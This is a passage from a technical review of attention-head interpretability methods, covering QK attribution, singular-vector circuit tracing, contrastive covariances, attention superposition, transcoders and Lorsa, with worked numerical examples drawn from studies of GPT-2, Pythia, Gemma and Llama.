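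s_ij = (1/√d) Σ_l ‖q_l‖ ‖k_l‖ cos(φ_l + Δ θ_l)

where q_l and k_l are the l-th pieces before rotation, φ_l is the angle between them, Δ is the distance between the two tokens, and θ_l is the rotation per token. The content of the tokens determines the lengths and φ_l, and their positions determine Δ.

The weight of a feature pair then depends on the distance between the two tokens. If a pair uses only one piece, with φ = 0, and that piece rotates by 1 radian per token, the cosine is 0.54 at a distance of one token and −0.99 at three, so the same two features can raise a score or lower it. If the piece rotates by 0.001 radians per token, the cosine stays close to 1 at both distances. Kamath and colleagues say that QK attribution extends to all the common kinds of attention that they know of, but a label such as "Aunt matches Aunt" is incomplete without the distances at which it holds. The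 post *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* proposes a way to keep one fixed matrix even with rotary and constant terms. It builds on methods that use the singular vectors of W instead of a feature dictionary.

SAE errors are a more basic limitation. An error at one position interacts with every feature at the other, so if the largest terms contain errors, QK attribution can measure how much of the score is unexplained but can't identify the cause.

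The number of pairs is also a problem. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, a project from the winter of 2023–24, tried to find the few pairs that matter in three layers of GPT-2 small. The researchers trained one dictionary for queries and another for keys, each with 2,400 features. They trained the dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern, because much of the variation in scores has little or no effect on the pattern. In the toy head, for instance, raising the score of "park" from −5 to −2 would increase its weight only from 0.00007 to 0.0015.

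The two dictionaries and the layer's 12 heads give about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head. A learned mask removed more than 99.9% of these and left between 25,000 and 51,000, while the reconstructed patterns stayed close to the originals. The reduction is less impressive than it looks because between 80% and 95% of the features in each dictionary were dead, so at most about 2.8 million combinations involved two live features.

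The remaining pairs may explain why several heads can appear to do the same job. In layer 10, different query features matched the same key feature for names. One query feature was active on prepositions and conjunctions, and another on titles that usually come before a name. These pairs affected a known name mover head to different degrees, so heads that all move names may do so in different contexts.

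### From one prompt to a rule

A list of feature pairs explains one score on one prompt, so readers can easily overgeneralize from it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) gives an example from a head in Haiku that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". On individual prompts, QK attribution pairs a feature for "1" at the key with a feature for the three-digit ending at the query. This suggests that the head connects the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had suggested a cut-off.

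Friedman and colleagues try to extract general rules from the start. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and used an existing SAE for the residual stream that enters the layer. For an output feature with encoder vector u, they compute two numbers:

value score of key feature k = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attention score of query feature q and key feature k = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

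If both are positive, the result is a skip-gram rule, [k] … [q] → u, which predicts that the output feature u will be active when k occurs anywhere before q. The single rule [If] … [then] is almost enough to describe one feature in the first layer. Another feature, which responds to text about cars, needs a longer list of rules, with keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" and queries such as "cruise" and "seat".

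The dictionary has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs. To narrow them down, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient, which measures how much each pair affects the output feature on a small set of texts. Ranking by the gradient identified more of the texts on which the output feature was active, with fewer rules, but it also produced more false positives.

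About 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe a majority of features well. Features in later layers were harder to predict and needed more rules. The test is fairly lenient because it compares the texts on which a feature is most active with random texts on which it is inactive, and random texts contain few near misses. The researchers recognise that an overly broad rule can therefore score well. A list of 100 rules is also a long explanation for one feature.

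Skip-gram rules don't capture competition between keys. One feature in GPT-2's first layer is normally active at "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but not if the address contains "twitter". The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so it has little direct effect on the output. But its attention score with "com" is higher than that of "://", 0.097 against 0.079, so it draws attention away from "://". Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, because the feature is active only when a distracting key is missing.

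Most features with a skip-gram rule had at least one such distractor. Distractors were common even in the first layer, where the paper gives the share of these features that had one as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram also contained the distractor. When the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, the output feature in the first layer became weaker with each copy. Someone who looks only at the texts that activate a feature is unlikely to find distractors, because the evidence is in the texts where the feature stays off.

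Competition also lets a head count. Suppose a head divides its attention between the first token of the text and every occurrence of "games", with equal scores. One occurrence gets half of the attention, two together get two thirds, and three together get three quarters. An output feature that reads only from "games" therefore grows with the number of occurrences. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 that tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times.

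Their rules still assume that a single feature at each position determines the attention, and that the head copies the same key feature that attracts its attention. Both assumptions can fail. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, at least two independent pairs of features contributed to one score, so a one-pair rule would describe it only partly. A head might also attend to the previous token because of its position but copy the fact that it is an adjective.

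### Reading roles from the weights

The weight of a feature pair does not depend on any text, so researchers can also study it without running the model. Liu and Deng (2026) did this for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They passed every feature's direction through the next layer's query and key matrices and computed a score for every pair. A softmax across the whole dictionary then gave the share of attention that each feature, as a query, would give to each feature as a key.

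A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten best keys receive more than 95% of its simulated attention. A feature is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their simulated attention on average. The table shows the averages over all layers.

| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
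| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

The percentages depend on the thresholds. If ten keys need to receive only half of the attention, 72.8% of Gemma-2-9B's features and 21.1% of Llama's count as query specialists. Llama's dictionary has twice as many features, which may explain part of the difference between the models. If a larger SAE splits one direction into two features of half the length, then, ignoring normalisation, each has half the original score and is less likely to pass the threshold.

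The simulation also differs from real text. It makes each feature compete with thousands of others that would rarely be active together, and normalises each direction as if it were alone at its position. Its score formula has no term for position, although all three models use rotary embeddings.

Liu and Deng therefore checked the roles by removing features from the model as it processed real text. For each specialist or hub, they also removed a comparison feature that had a direction of similar length, was active at the same position, and met neither criterion in any head.

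Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention more than removing its comparison feature in 93–100% of cases. The median change (KL divergence) ranged from 0.010 to 0.246 depending on the layer, compared with less than 0.002 for the comparison features. For scale, a head that splits its attention equally between two tokens and then shifts to 62% and 38% has changed by about 0.03. The effect is therefore often noticeable, at least on the text where the feature is most active, which was the only text tested for each feature.

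Key hubs also had larger effects than their comparison features in 88–98% of cases, but removing a hub typically changed the average attention from later positions by only about 0.001. Averaging over many later positions may hide a large effect on a few of them, so this average is not enough to judge how important hubs are.

Some of the patterns match the models' architecture. Gemma 2 alternates between layers that attend to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text, and its number of specialists rises and falls with the same two-layer period. Llama has neither the alternation nor the pattern.

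Liu and Deng also compared these roles with what the features predict. In Gemma and in Llama's later layers, features that promote a coherent group of output words tend to have weaker attention scores than other features. In Llama's early layers, features that respond to particular input words can have stronger scores than the rest. A feature with no obvious meaning in terms of words may therefore still affect where the next layer attends, and the usual labelling of features by the texts that activate them can miss this.

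## Finding query and key directions without a trained dictionary

QK attribution depends on the quality of its feature dictionary, and dictionaries leave errors, miss cases and change from one training run to the next. Researchers can also get directions from a head's own weights without any training, or find them by comparing the head's queries and keys on well-chosen prompts.

### Matched pairs of directions

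A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For W = W_Qᵀ W_K, it gives

W = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

√d · s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

The query directions u_k are orthonormal, and so are the key directions v_k. The singular value σ_k is the weight on the pair (u_k, v_k). Unlike the features in QK attribution, each query direction interacts with exactly one key direction, so a head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 terms, one for each dimension of the head.

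As an example, suppose the residual stream is two-dimensional and the matrix W, which already includes the division by √d, has rows (6, 4) and (8, −3). Its query directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and its key directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector is (1, 0.5) at the second "Aunt", (0.4, 0.2) at "Sally" and (0, 0.2) at "Bob".

| Singular value | Query projection | Key projection, "Sally" | Key projection, "Bob" | Adds to "Sally" | Adds to "Bob" |
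| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These equal the contributions of the "Aunt" and "name" feature pairs in the earlier toy example because the numbers were chosen to make them agree. The SVD is exact for any matrix, whether or not the singular directions mean anything. A singular pair also raises the score when both projections are negative, since the minus signs cancel, so one pair can capture two unrelated matches.

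### When singular vectors match features

Several earlier studies noticed that singular vectors often line up with features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) investigates why. It is surprising that even one feature lines up with a singular vector, and more surprising that several do, because singular vectors are at right angles to each other and features in superposition usually are not.

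One experiment added an attention head to the small network from "Toy Models of Superposition". The network represented 20 features in 10 dimensions and had to recover which features were active. The head had to attend to keys containing one chosen feature when the query contained another. After training, W had a single large singular value, and the corresponding left and right singular vectors lay along the two chosen features. In a larger version with 20 feature pairs, all 40 features matched singular vectors, and the pairs with higher target scores had larger singular values.

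For a single pair of features x and y, they proved that training leads to a matrix of rank 1 with

u ∝ G_X⁻¹ x and v ∝ G_Y⁻¹ y

where G_X is the sum of d dᵀ over all the feature directions d that can occur in the query, and G_Y is the same for the key. If the features spread evenly in all directions, G_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and u lies exactly along x. Otherwise u tilts away from features that overlap with x. Suppose the query features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head should respond only to the first. Then u points along (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the first feature and 0 with the second. The singular vector is a good detector for the feature, but it is not the direction in which the model stores it.

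Features in real models are far from evenly spread. Franco and colleagues measured a deviation of 10 to 55 in GPT-2, depending on the layer, using SAE directions as a stand-in for features. Their proof of approximate alignment requires a deviation below 0.5. In the toy model, alignment held at much larger deviations, with an average cosine above 0.75 even near the top of GPT-2's range. But this test favoured alignment, because the features of interest started at right angles to one another and the distortion stretched the space along only one direction.

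The features are orthogonal because the network's other task is to recover them, and overlapping features are harder to recover. So once a singular vector aligns with the most important feature, the other features become orthogonal to that vector. A language model has no explicit penalty for overlap, though interference between features presumably hurts its performance too.

Nobody can observe the true features of a real model, so the researchers tested a prediction instead. If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few singular pairs should account for most of the head's preference. Because softmax depends only on differences between scores, they decomposed the relative score:

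r_ij = s_ij − (average of s_im over the other positions m)

If "park" scores 0 in the example above, the relative score of "Sally" is 4.25, of which the first singular pair contributes 4.

The researchers examined heads in Pythia-160M that earlier work had identified in the indirect-object circuit. One to four singular pairs were typically enough to reach the relative score, and the number required fell during training. Few pairs were also enough in GPT-2 small in most cases. When the researchers randomly rotated Pythia's singular vectors but kept the singular values, the sparsity disappeared. A few large singular values therefore cannot explain the sparsity, and some of the largest contributions came from pairs with the smallest singular values.

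The count somewhat overstates sparsity because it includes only the largest positive terms needed to reach the total, and negative terms lower that total. The Pythia result also comes from one prompt, and some heads were much less sparse than others. Still, the rotation test is good evidence that these directions matter for the head's computation, although it does not show that each one represents a property a person would recognise.

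### Tracing circuits through singular vectors

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used this sparsity to follow signals between heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Their traces showed redundant paths in more detail than earlier studies had. The latest version of the approach is ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. It explains one high attention weight at a time:

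1. Choose a head and a pair of positions.
2. Write the residual stream vector at the reading position as the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers.
3. Project each of these outputs onto each query direction u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates.
4. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight, then remove candidates from the top of the list until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges in the circuit.

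The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It repeats the analysis at the source position with the key directions, and then for the earlier heads that wrote the signals.

The estimate in step 4 accounts for competition between positions. If a candidate adds c_m to the score of position m, its credit for the attention to position j is proportional to the average of

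a_j (c_j − Σ_m a_m c_m)

as all the scores grow from zero to their actual values. A candidate that raises every score equally gets no credit. An earlier version of the method chose components and directions separately and replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. On indirect-object prompts, ACC++ reduced the average circuit from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2-2B.

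The smaller circuits show that GPT-2 handles the two name orders differently. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" with the automatic label "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and name mover head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the recipient comes first, head 9.9 receives different signals, with more general labels about parallel structure. This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that GPT-2's positional signal depends on the word "and". Pythia's circuits differed more with the prompt's wording than with the name order.

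In another example, the prompt to Gemma-2-2B was an English sentence in which Mary gives someone a book and a card, followed by a French translation that stopped after "une". The model predicted "carte" with 99% probability, compared with about 8% without the English sentence. The trace for "carte" includes two heads that attend from "une" to "card" and supply about 19% of the logit. Neither head is in the trace for the runner-up, "lettre".

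The labels are the weaker part of the method. A language model described each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a judge model then tried to use the description to tell such texts from random ones. The share of signals that passed a significance test was 63% for GPT-2 small, 50% for Pythia-160M and 31% for Gemma-2-2B. Median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 respectively. Guessing gives 0.5, and SAE features scored 0.76 in earlier work. Franco and colleagues describe their results as approaching the SAE result, which is fair for GPT-2 but not for Gemma.

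ACC++ also does not trace signals back through MLP layers. It can show that an MLP wrote the signal that attracted a head's attention, but not what caused the MLP to write it.

### Contrasting matched and mismatched keys

Singular vectors of W show what a head could respond to, but researchers then have to work out what each direction means. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start with a chosen property and look for the directions that encode it.

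For each query q, they take a key k⁺ that matches it on the property and a key k⁻ that does not, with everything else the same on average. They then compute

ΔC = average of q (k⁺)ᵀ − average of q (k⁻)ᵀ

Anything unrelated to the property contributes equally to both averages and cancels in ΔC. An SVD of ΔC gives the directions that carry the property, with the left singular vectors in query space and the right ones in key space. The researchers keep the fewest directions that account for 99% of the sum of squared singular values, and call this number the property's rank.

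For example, let a query be (z, w), a matching key (z, t) and a mismatched key (−z, t), where z is the property and each letter is +1 or −1 at random. The average for matching pairs has a 1 in its top left corner, the average for mismatched pairs has a −1 there, and both have zeros elsewhere. Their difference has a single non-zero entry, so the SVD gives the first coordinate as both the query and the key direction. The matching and mismatched keys must differ only in the property. If the second number in every key equals the first, the key direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the property with something irrelevant.

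Lee and colleagues first trained small heads on an artificial task with two properties of known rank. The method recovered both ranks when a head had enough dimensions for both properties. When a head had too few, it represented the properties in overlapping directions, and the method recovered the wrong ranks.

Some heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct pick out the items of a requested category from a list. For these heads, the matching keys were items in the category, and the mismatched keys were the other items. The contrasts for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank 1. This result is less informative than it seems, because all the queries in the fruit contrast, for example, request the same category and are probably nearly identical. ΔC is then close to that one query multiplied by the difference between the average matching and mismatched keys, which has rank 1 whatever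 the head does.

The intervention is more convincing. For two items from different categories, swapping the parts of their keys that lie in the space spanned by the five directions moved much of the attention from one item to the other. Swapping a random five-dimensional part moved far less. Some attention stayed where it was, so the head must also use information outside this space.

The second study examined binding, or how a model keeps track of what belongs with what. Each prompt placed nine objects in nine lettered boxes and ended with a question such as which box the jam was in. Earlier work had suggested that models use both the pair's position in the list (the jam came second) and the object's identity.

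To isolate position, the researchers kept the same objects and question but shuffled the order, and contrasted the box at the correct place in the list with the others. To isolate identity, they changed the object in the question and contrasted the original object's box with the new one's. Position usually had rank 2 or 3 and identity rank 9 or 10. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had a negligible effect.

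Researchers can use the same directions to split each attention score into a position part, an identity part and a remainder. In one example, the position part favoured one wrong box and the identity part favoured another. These errors are easy to miss in the final attention weights. If the position and identity spaces overlap, the split depends on which part they remove first.

### Heads as gated channels

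A head's OV circuit has an SVD too:

W_O W_V = Σ_l ω_l o_l r_lᵀ

where r_l is a direction the head reads at the source and o_l is the direction in which it writes. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), Cho, Yang and colleagues combine this with the SVD of the QK matrix and treat each head as a gated channel. The two tokens must match a query direction and its paired key direction, which raises the score. The source token must also project onto some r_l, or the head has little to copy. Before weighting by attention, the length of the copied vector is

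√(Σ_l ω_l² (r_l · x_j)²)

This is the vector length that Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied attention weights by, now split into separate directions.

Cho and colleagues automatically labelled the top three query, key and reading directions of all 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B. In one layer 11 head, the second query direction responds to words about festivals, and the paired key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. The head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween" and copies Halloween-related content. Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention. Other directions in the same head concern locations, so the head's different functions can have their own labels.

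The paper also proposes as a general rule that words with little meaning of their own, such as "he", absorb information from more specific words, such as "Newton". Words that had a larger effect on the model's answers did tend to project more strongly onto the top key and reading directions, so heads may copy more from those words.

Many of the directions had a label score of zero. Cho and colleagues warn that high scores would not prove that the directions are meaningful, because random features can also get plausible labels. Using only the top three directions is another weakness, because directions with small singular values can matter, as they did in Pythia.

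### Comparison with trained dictionaries

The methods differ most in how much computation they need. Training a dictionary can take billions of activation vectors, while ACC++ needs one SVD per head and one run of the model per prompt. Tracing a prompt took 5–10 seconds on ordinary processors for GPT-2 small and about a minute on a GPU for Gemma-2-2B. Labelling is slower, and about 51,000 signals took roughly five days on machines with four GPUs each. For models with rotary embeddings, ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors and keeps W fixed, so it does not need a new SVD for each distance between tokens. The projections still depend on position.

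A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 singular pairs, while a dictionary can have tens of thousands of features. An induction head has to match any of about 50,000 tokens with an earlier copy, so it cannot have a separate singular pair for each token. When Franco, Loughridge and Crovella gave a toy head more feature pairs than dimensions, the least important feature pairs all shared the weakest singular pair, where they could interfere with each other. Most of the other singular vectors still matched one feature each. A dictionary can represent overlapping features separately, but it does not remove the head's limit, because its pair weights are computed with the same matrix W.

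With contrastive covariance, the researcher chooses the property in advance, so there is no need to search for labels. The method therefore cannot discover a property that nobody thought to test, although a large remainder in the scores shows that something is missing. Dictionaries and singular vectors can both reveal unexpected properties, but their labels may be wrong.

The interventions also test different things. Lee and colleagues showed that their directions control where a head attends, but did not show how much the model's answer depends on that head. Removing ACC++ signals changed performance on the indirect-object task more than removing random signals did, while barely altering the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues went further by editing dictionary features and changing Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers as predicted. No comparable test of singular vectors has yet succeeded in a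 model of that size.

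## Replacing attention layers with sparse units

QK attribution, singular vectors and contrastive covariances all explain one attention head at a time. But several heads may jointly produce a single attention behaviour, and each head may contribute to several behaviours. This hypothesis is called attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons, and the behaviours are called attention units. If it is right, even a perfect explanation of one head covers only parts of several units. Several groups have therefore trained networks that imitate an attention layer but represent each unit separately.

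### Units that share heads

In May 2023, Anthropic researchers trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. A skip-trigram is a pattern [A] … [B] → [C], in which C tends to follow B if A occurred earlier. One head cannot handle two skip-trigrams without errors if they share A but differ in B and C, because its OV circuit copies the same thing from A whatever B is. When there were more such skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

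Two heads can implement three skip-trigrams, as in this invented example. Head 1 adds 2, −1 and 1 to the logits of X, Y and Z, respectively, whenever it attends to A, and head 2 adds −1, 2 and 1 to the same logits whenever it attends to A.

| Current token | Heads that attend to A | Logits of X, Y, Z | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | Head 1 | 2, −1, 1 | X |
| Q | Head 2 | −1, 2, 1 | Y |
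| R | Both | 1, 1, 2 | Z |

On R, head 1 alone would predict X and head 2 alone would predict Y. Only their sum predicts Z, so a researcher who studied either head by itself would misinterpret it.

The early toy models may not have shown superposition. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a follow-up with two heads. One head promoted an answer, and the other cancelled it when the earlier token was not the one that all the skip-trigrams shared. Because each head had a separate function, this looked more like combining simple behaviours into a complex one than like superposition.

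Anthropic's toy model of January 2024 is a better analogue of the five features squeezed into two dimensions in "Toy Models of Superposition". It has five attention units, each with an attention pattern A_k and a fixed random OV matrix W_k. The researchers generate random residual stream vectors X, apply all five units, add up the results and apply a ReLU. A smaller network has to produce the same output with two heads. It learns two numbers for each unit, m_k = (m_k1, m_k2), and uses them to mix both the patterns and the OV matrices:

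pattern of head h = Σ_k m_kh A_k

OV matrix of head h = Σ_l m_lh W_l

Multiplying out the two heads gives

output = ReLU(Σ_k Σ_l (m_k · m_l) A_k X W_l)

The terms with k = l are the five units. In the other terms, the network attends where one unit should but copies what another should, and the dot product m_k · m_l sets the size of this error. When the researchers plotted the five vectors m_k, the arrangement strongly resembled those in the earlier feature models.

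Such errors do little harm if they are rare, so the patterns and OV matrices in this model consist mostly of zeros. Superposition tended not to appear with dense OV matrices, presumably because every wrong combination then writes something. The toy model shows that sharing heads can be useful, but not how a transformer would compute patterns for units in superposition, because the network receives the five correct patterns as inputs.

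### A wide replacement layer

The most direct way to find the units is to train an attention layer with many more heads than the original, make it reproduce the original's output, and push every head to be simple. Each head of the new layer should then be one unit. Jermyn and colleagues tried this and reported on it in 2025. To keep the heads simple they penalised each one by

(‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

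where W_QK and W_OV are the matrices of the head's two circuits and ‖·‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

An example in which all singular values equal 1 shows why β has to lie between ½ and 1. Two unrelated skip-trigrams each match one pair of directions and copy one direction. As separate heads, they have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. In a single head, both norms are 2, so the penalty is 4^β, which is more than 2 when β is above ½, and the penalty therefore favors separate heads. An induction unit that matches on N directions and copies M directions has a penalty of (NM)^β as one head. Splitting it into M heads that each copy one direction gives a total penalty of M × N^β, which is larger when β is below 1, so the penalty favors keeping the unit in one head.

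Some heads in the new layer implemented particular skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues think their training setup was probably the cause. They had trouble scaling the layer to large numbers of heads, and they had to choose many settings without a clear measure for comparing versions. They still believe the approach can work, though not easily, and they turned to simpler networks that each address part of the problem.

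### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder uses the model's attention patterns instead of learning its own. It takes in the residual stream vectors of a whole text and predicts the attention layer's output.

1. An encoder computes the strength of each feature k at each source position j, as in an SAE: f_k(j) = ReLU(e_k · x_j + b_k).
2. Each feature has a fixed set of weights c_kh, one per head, and moves along its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns: z_k(i) = Σ_j (Σ_h c_kh a_ij^h) f_k(j), where a_ij^h is the weight that head h puts on position j.
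3. A decoder adds up the feature directions at the destination: Σ_k z_k(i) d_k.

Suppose a feature for "Sally" has strength 2 at the "Sally" token and mixes two heads with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the heads put 0.97 and 0.5 of their attention on "Sally", the feature reaches the second "Aunt" with strength 2 × (0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 1.56. Unlike an attention-output SAE feature, it can be observed at both the source and destination tokens.

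The mixture also includes a pattern in which every position attends only to itself. This lets the transcoder model an MLP layer as well, if its target is the residual stream after the whole layer. With that target, many features acted only at their own position. Far fewer did so when the target was the attention output alone.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on layers of an 18-layer transformer. One feature attends to surprising tokens, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Another tracks the emotional tone of a sentence and changes sign when a negation reverses that tone. Because the mixing weights can be negative, some features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. The researchers don't know what these features are for but compare them to edge detectors.

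They then tested attention superposition by training a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, with more attention between unrelated tokens.

This result has at least two explanations. One is that a unit exists only in the combination of several heads, like the third skip-trigram in the example above. The other is that a transcoder restricted to one head per feature has to duplicate features that several heads share. If two heads both perform induction, for example, it needs two copies of each induction feature where the normal version needs one. The worse attention patterns favour the first explanation, since a duplicate should have patterns as clean as the original's. But the researchers judged the patterns by looking at examples, and they call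 the whole result a moderate update towards superposition.

They also asked whether what a head copies is related to where it attends. To find out, they trained an encoder purely as an SAE, so that it could not adapt its features to how attention moves them, and added a decoder limited to one head per feature. The features were often fuzzy or had several functions. This model beat the ordinary one-head transcoder only when very few features were active and the error was high, and in most settings it did about as well or substantially worse. Learning features first and then studying how attention moves them therefore probably starts from the wrong features.

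### Two layers at once

Units may also span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained an SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, choosing those layers because they had the clearest induction heads. The joint SAE needed about half the L0 of two separate SAEs, and at equal L0 it lowered the normalised error by roughly 0.3.

They count this as significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers, but it is weaker evidence that attention *computations* do. Value vectors are linear functions of the residual stream, and much of what the stream holds at layer 4 is still there at layer 10. Separate SAEs need two features to represent a property present at both layers, while a joint SAE needs only one, even if the heads in the two layers use that property for different purposes.

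### Splitting the attention pattern itself

Neither transcoders nor value SAEs explain why a head attends where it does, because they take its pattern as given. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn the causes with a method they call QK diagonalisation. One encoder turns a head's queries into features and another does the same for its keys. Unlike in QK attribution, query feature k interacts only with key feature k:

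ŝ_ij = Σ_k p_k(i) r_k(j)

where p_k(i) and r_k(j) are the two features' strengths. A softmax turns these scores into a pattern, and training makes it match the real one while keeping few features active.

A singular value decomposition already gives such a diagonal form exactly, so learned pairs are useful only if far fewer of them are active at once than the head has dimensions. When L0, the number of active pairs, was kept well below the head's dimension, the normalised error barely fell to about 0.25.

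In almost every variation, about a thousand induction features produced nearly all the induction behavior, however many features the network had. In the single-head experiments, the remaining features were dead or almost never active. When the researchers trained on a whole layer together, they were active but cancelled each other out, because half raised attention scores and half lowered them.

The induction features were easy to interpret and often more abstract than token matching. Some performed induction on surnames, on words for directions, or on syllables in words that start with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the design prevented them from reproducing the rest of the pattern, and that single pairs of directions may not be enough to describe how attention forms. They moved on to features whose query and key sides each have several dimensions.

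### Lorsa

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) returned to the wide replacement layer and trained it successfully in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Their network, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), learns its own attention patterns. They call its units Lorsa heads.

1. Each unit uses a query matrix and a key matrix of the same size as an ordinary head's. These give attention weights a_ij through the usual softmax.
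2. The unit reads a single number from each source position: v_j = w_v · x_j.
3. It averages these numbers with the attention weights: z_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.
4. At each position, the layer keeps the K units with the largest z_i and drops the rest.
5. Each remaining unit adds z_i w_o to the output, where w_o is its fixed direction.

Training minimises the squared difference between Lorsa's output and the original layer's output, so Lorsa resembles a transcoder that can read from several positions. The terms a_ij v_j show how much each earlier token contributed to a unit, as in direct feature attribution, but here they involve only one attention pattern.

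In Pythia-160M, where attention heads have 64 dimensions, a sparse unit with its own full-size query and key matrices would need 130 parameters for every dimension of the residual stream: 64 for queries, 64 for keys, and one each for reading and writing. He and colleagues reduce this to an average of 4 per unit by having each group of 64 units share one set of query and key matrices.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
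| --- | --- | --- |
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | 6K | 32K |
| Separate query-key circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Performance dropped sharply when the replacement layer had fewer query-key circuits than the original layer had heads, or when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads.

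He and colleagues also tested whether Lorsa needs to learn new attention patterns. It left 12.4% of the variance unexplained when it kept the original query and key weights, 11.3% when it learned these weights from a random start, and 11.2% when it started from the original weights and could change them. Learning new patterns therefore helps, but only slightly. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the documentation for the group's software, now strongly recommends starting from the original weights.

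### What the units do

One unit in Pythia performs induction for the word "you". Its queries depend on the current token, and its keys on whether the same token came just before an earlier "you". The tokens it matches include "with", "thank" and "do", which often precede "you". The unit reads a feature for "you" or "your" and writes one that makes the model more likely to predict "you". Other units handle last names, abbreviations, "public static" in Java code, or Apple and its products, and some are attention sinks. In the ICLR 2026 version, He and colleagues add subtoken induction heads, which match characters instead of whole tokens.

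He and colleagues compared Lorsa's units with attention-output SAE features of the same model, using the automatic scoring described earlier, in which GPT-4o wrote and tested the descriptions. In 24 comparisons across Pythia's layers, with about 100 units and 100 features in each, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, and the other 15 were ties. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about one difference in 24. The two methods are roughly equal on this test. But Heap and colleagues found that scores of this kind can barely distinguish a trained transformer from a random one, so a tie is weak evidence of how faithful either method is.

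The arithmetic units in Llama 3.1 8B are more informative. Using path patching on the prompt "36+62=", He and colleagues found the units that matter at the last position, then tested each on all sums of two numbers below 100.

| Number read | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (36) | 27 to 43 | Ends in 4, 5 or 6 | Ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| Second (62) | 55 to 99 | 38 to 63 | Ends in 2 |

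Each condition fits several numbers, but together they leave only one pair. The first number must lie between 27 and 43 and end in 6, so it is 36. The second must lie between 55 and 63 and end in 2, so it is 62. Earlier work had found similar overlapping rules in MLP neurons. These units explain how the layer brings the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, but not how the model adds them.

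Another group of units attends from every later token in a sentence to words on one topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction. He et al. guess that these units keep the topic available for predicting later words, but did not test this.

Lorsa still leaves more of a layer's output unexplained than an SAE of the same layer does. Some gap is expected, because an SAE takes as input the same activation it reconstructs. More surprisingly, the two methods' errors are correlated: they tend to be large in the same layers and on the same tokens, and to point in similar directions. Both methods may therefore miss the same structure in the model.

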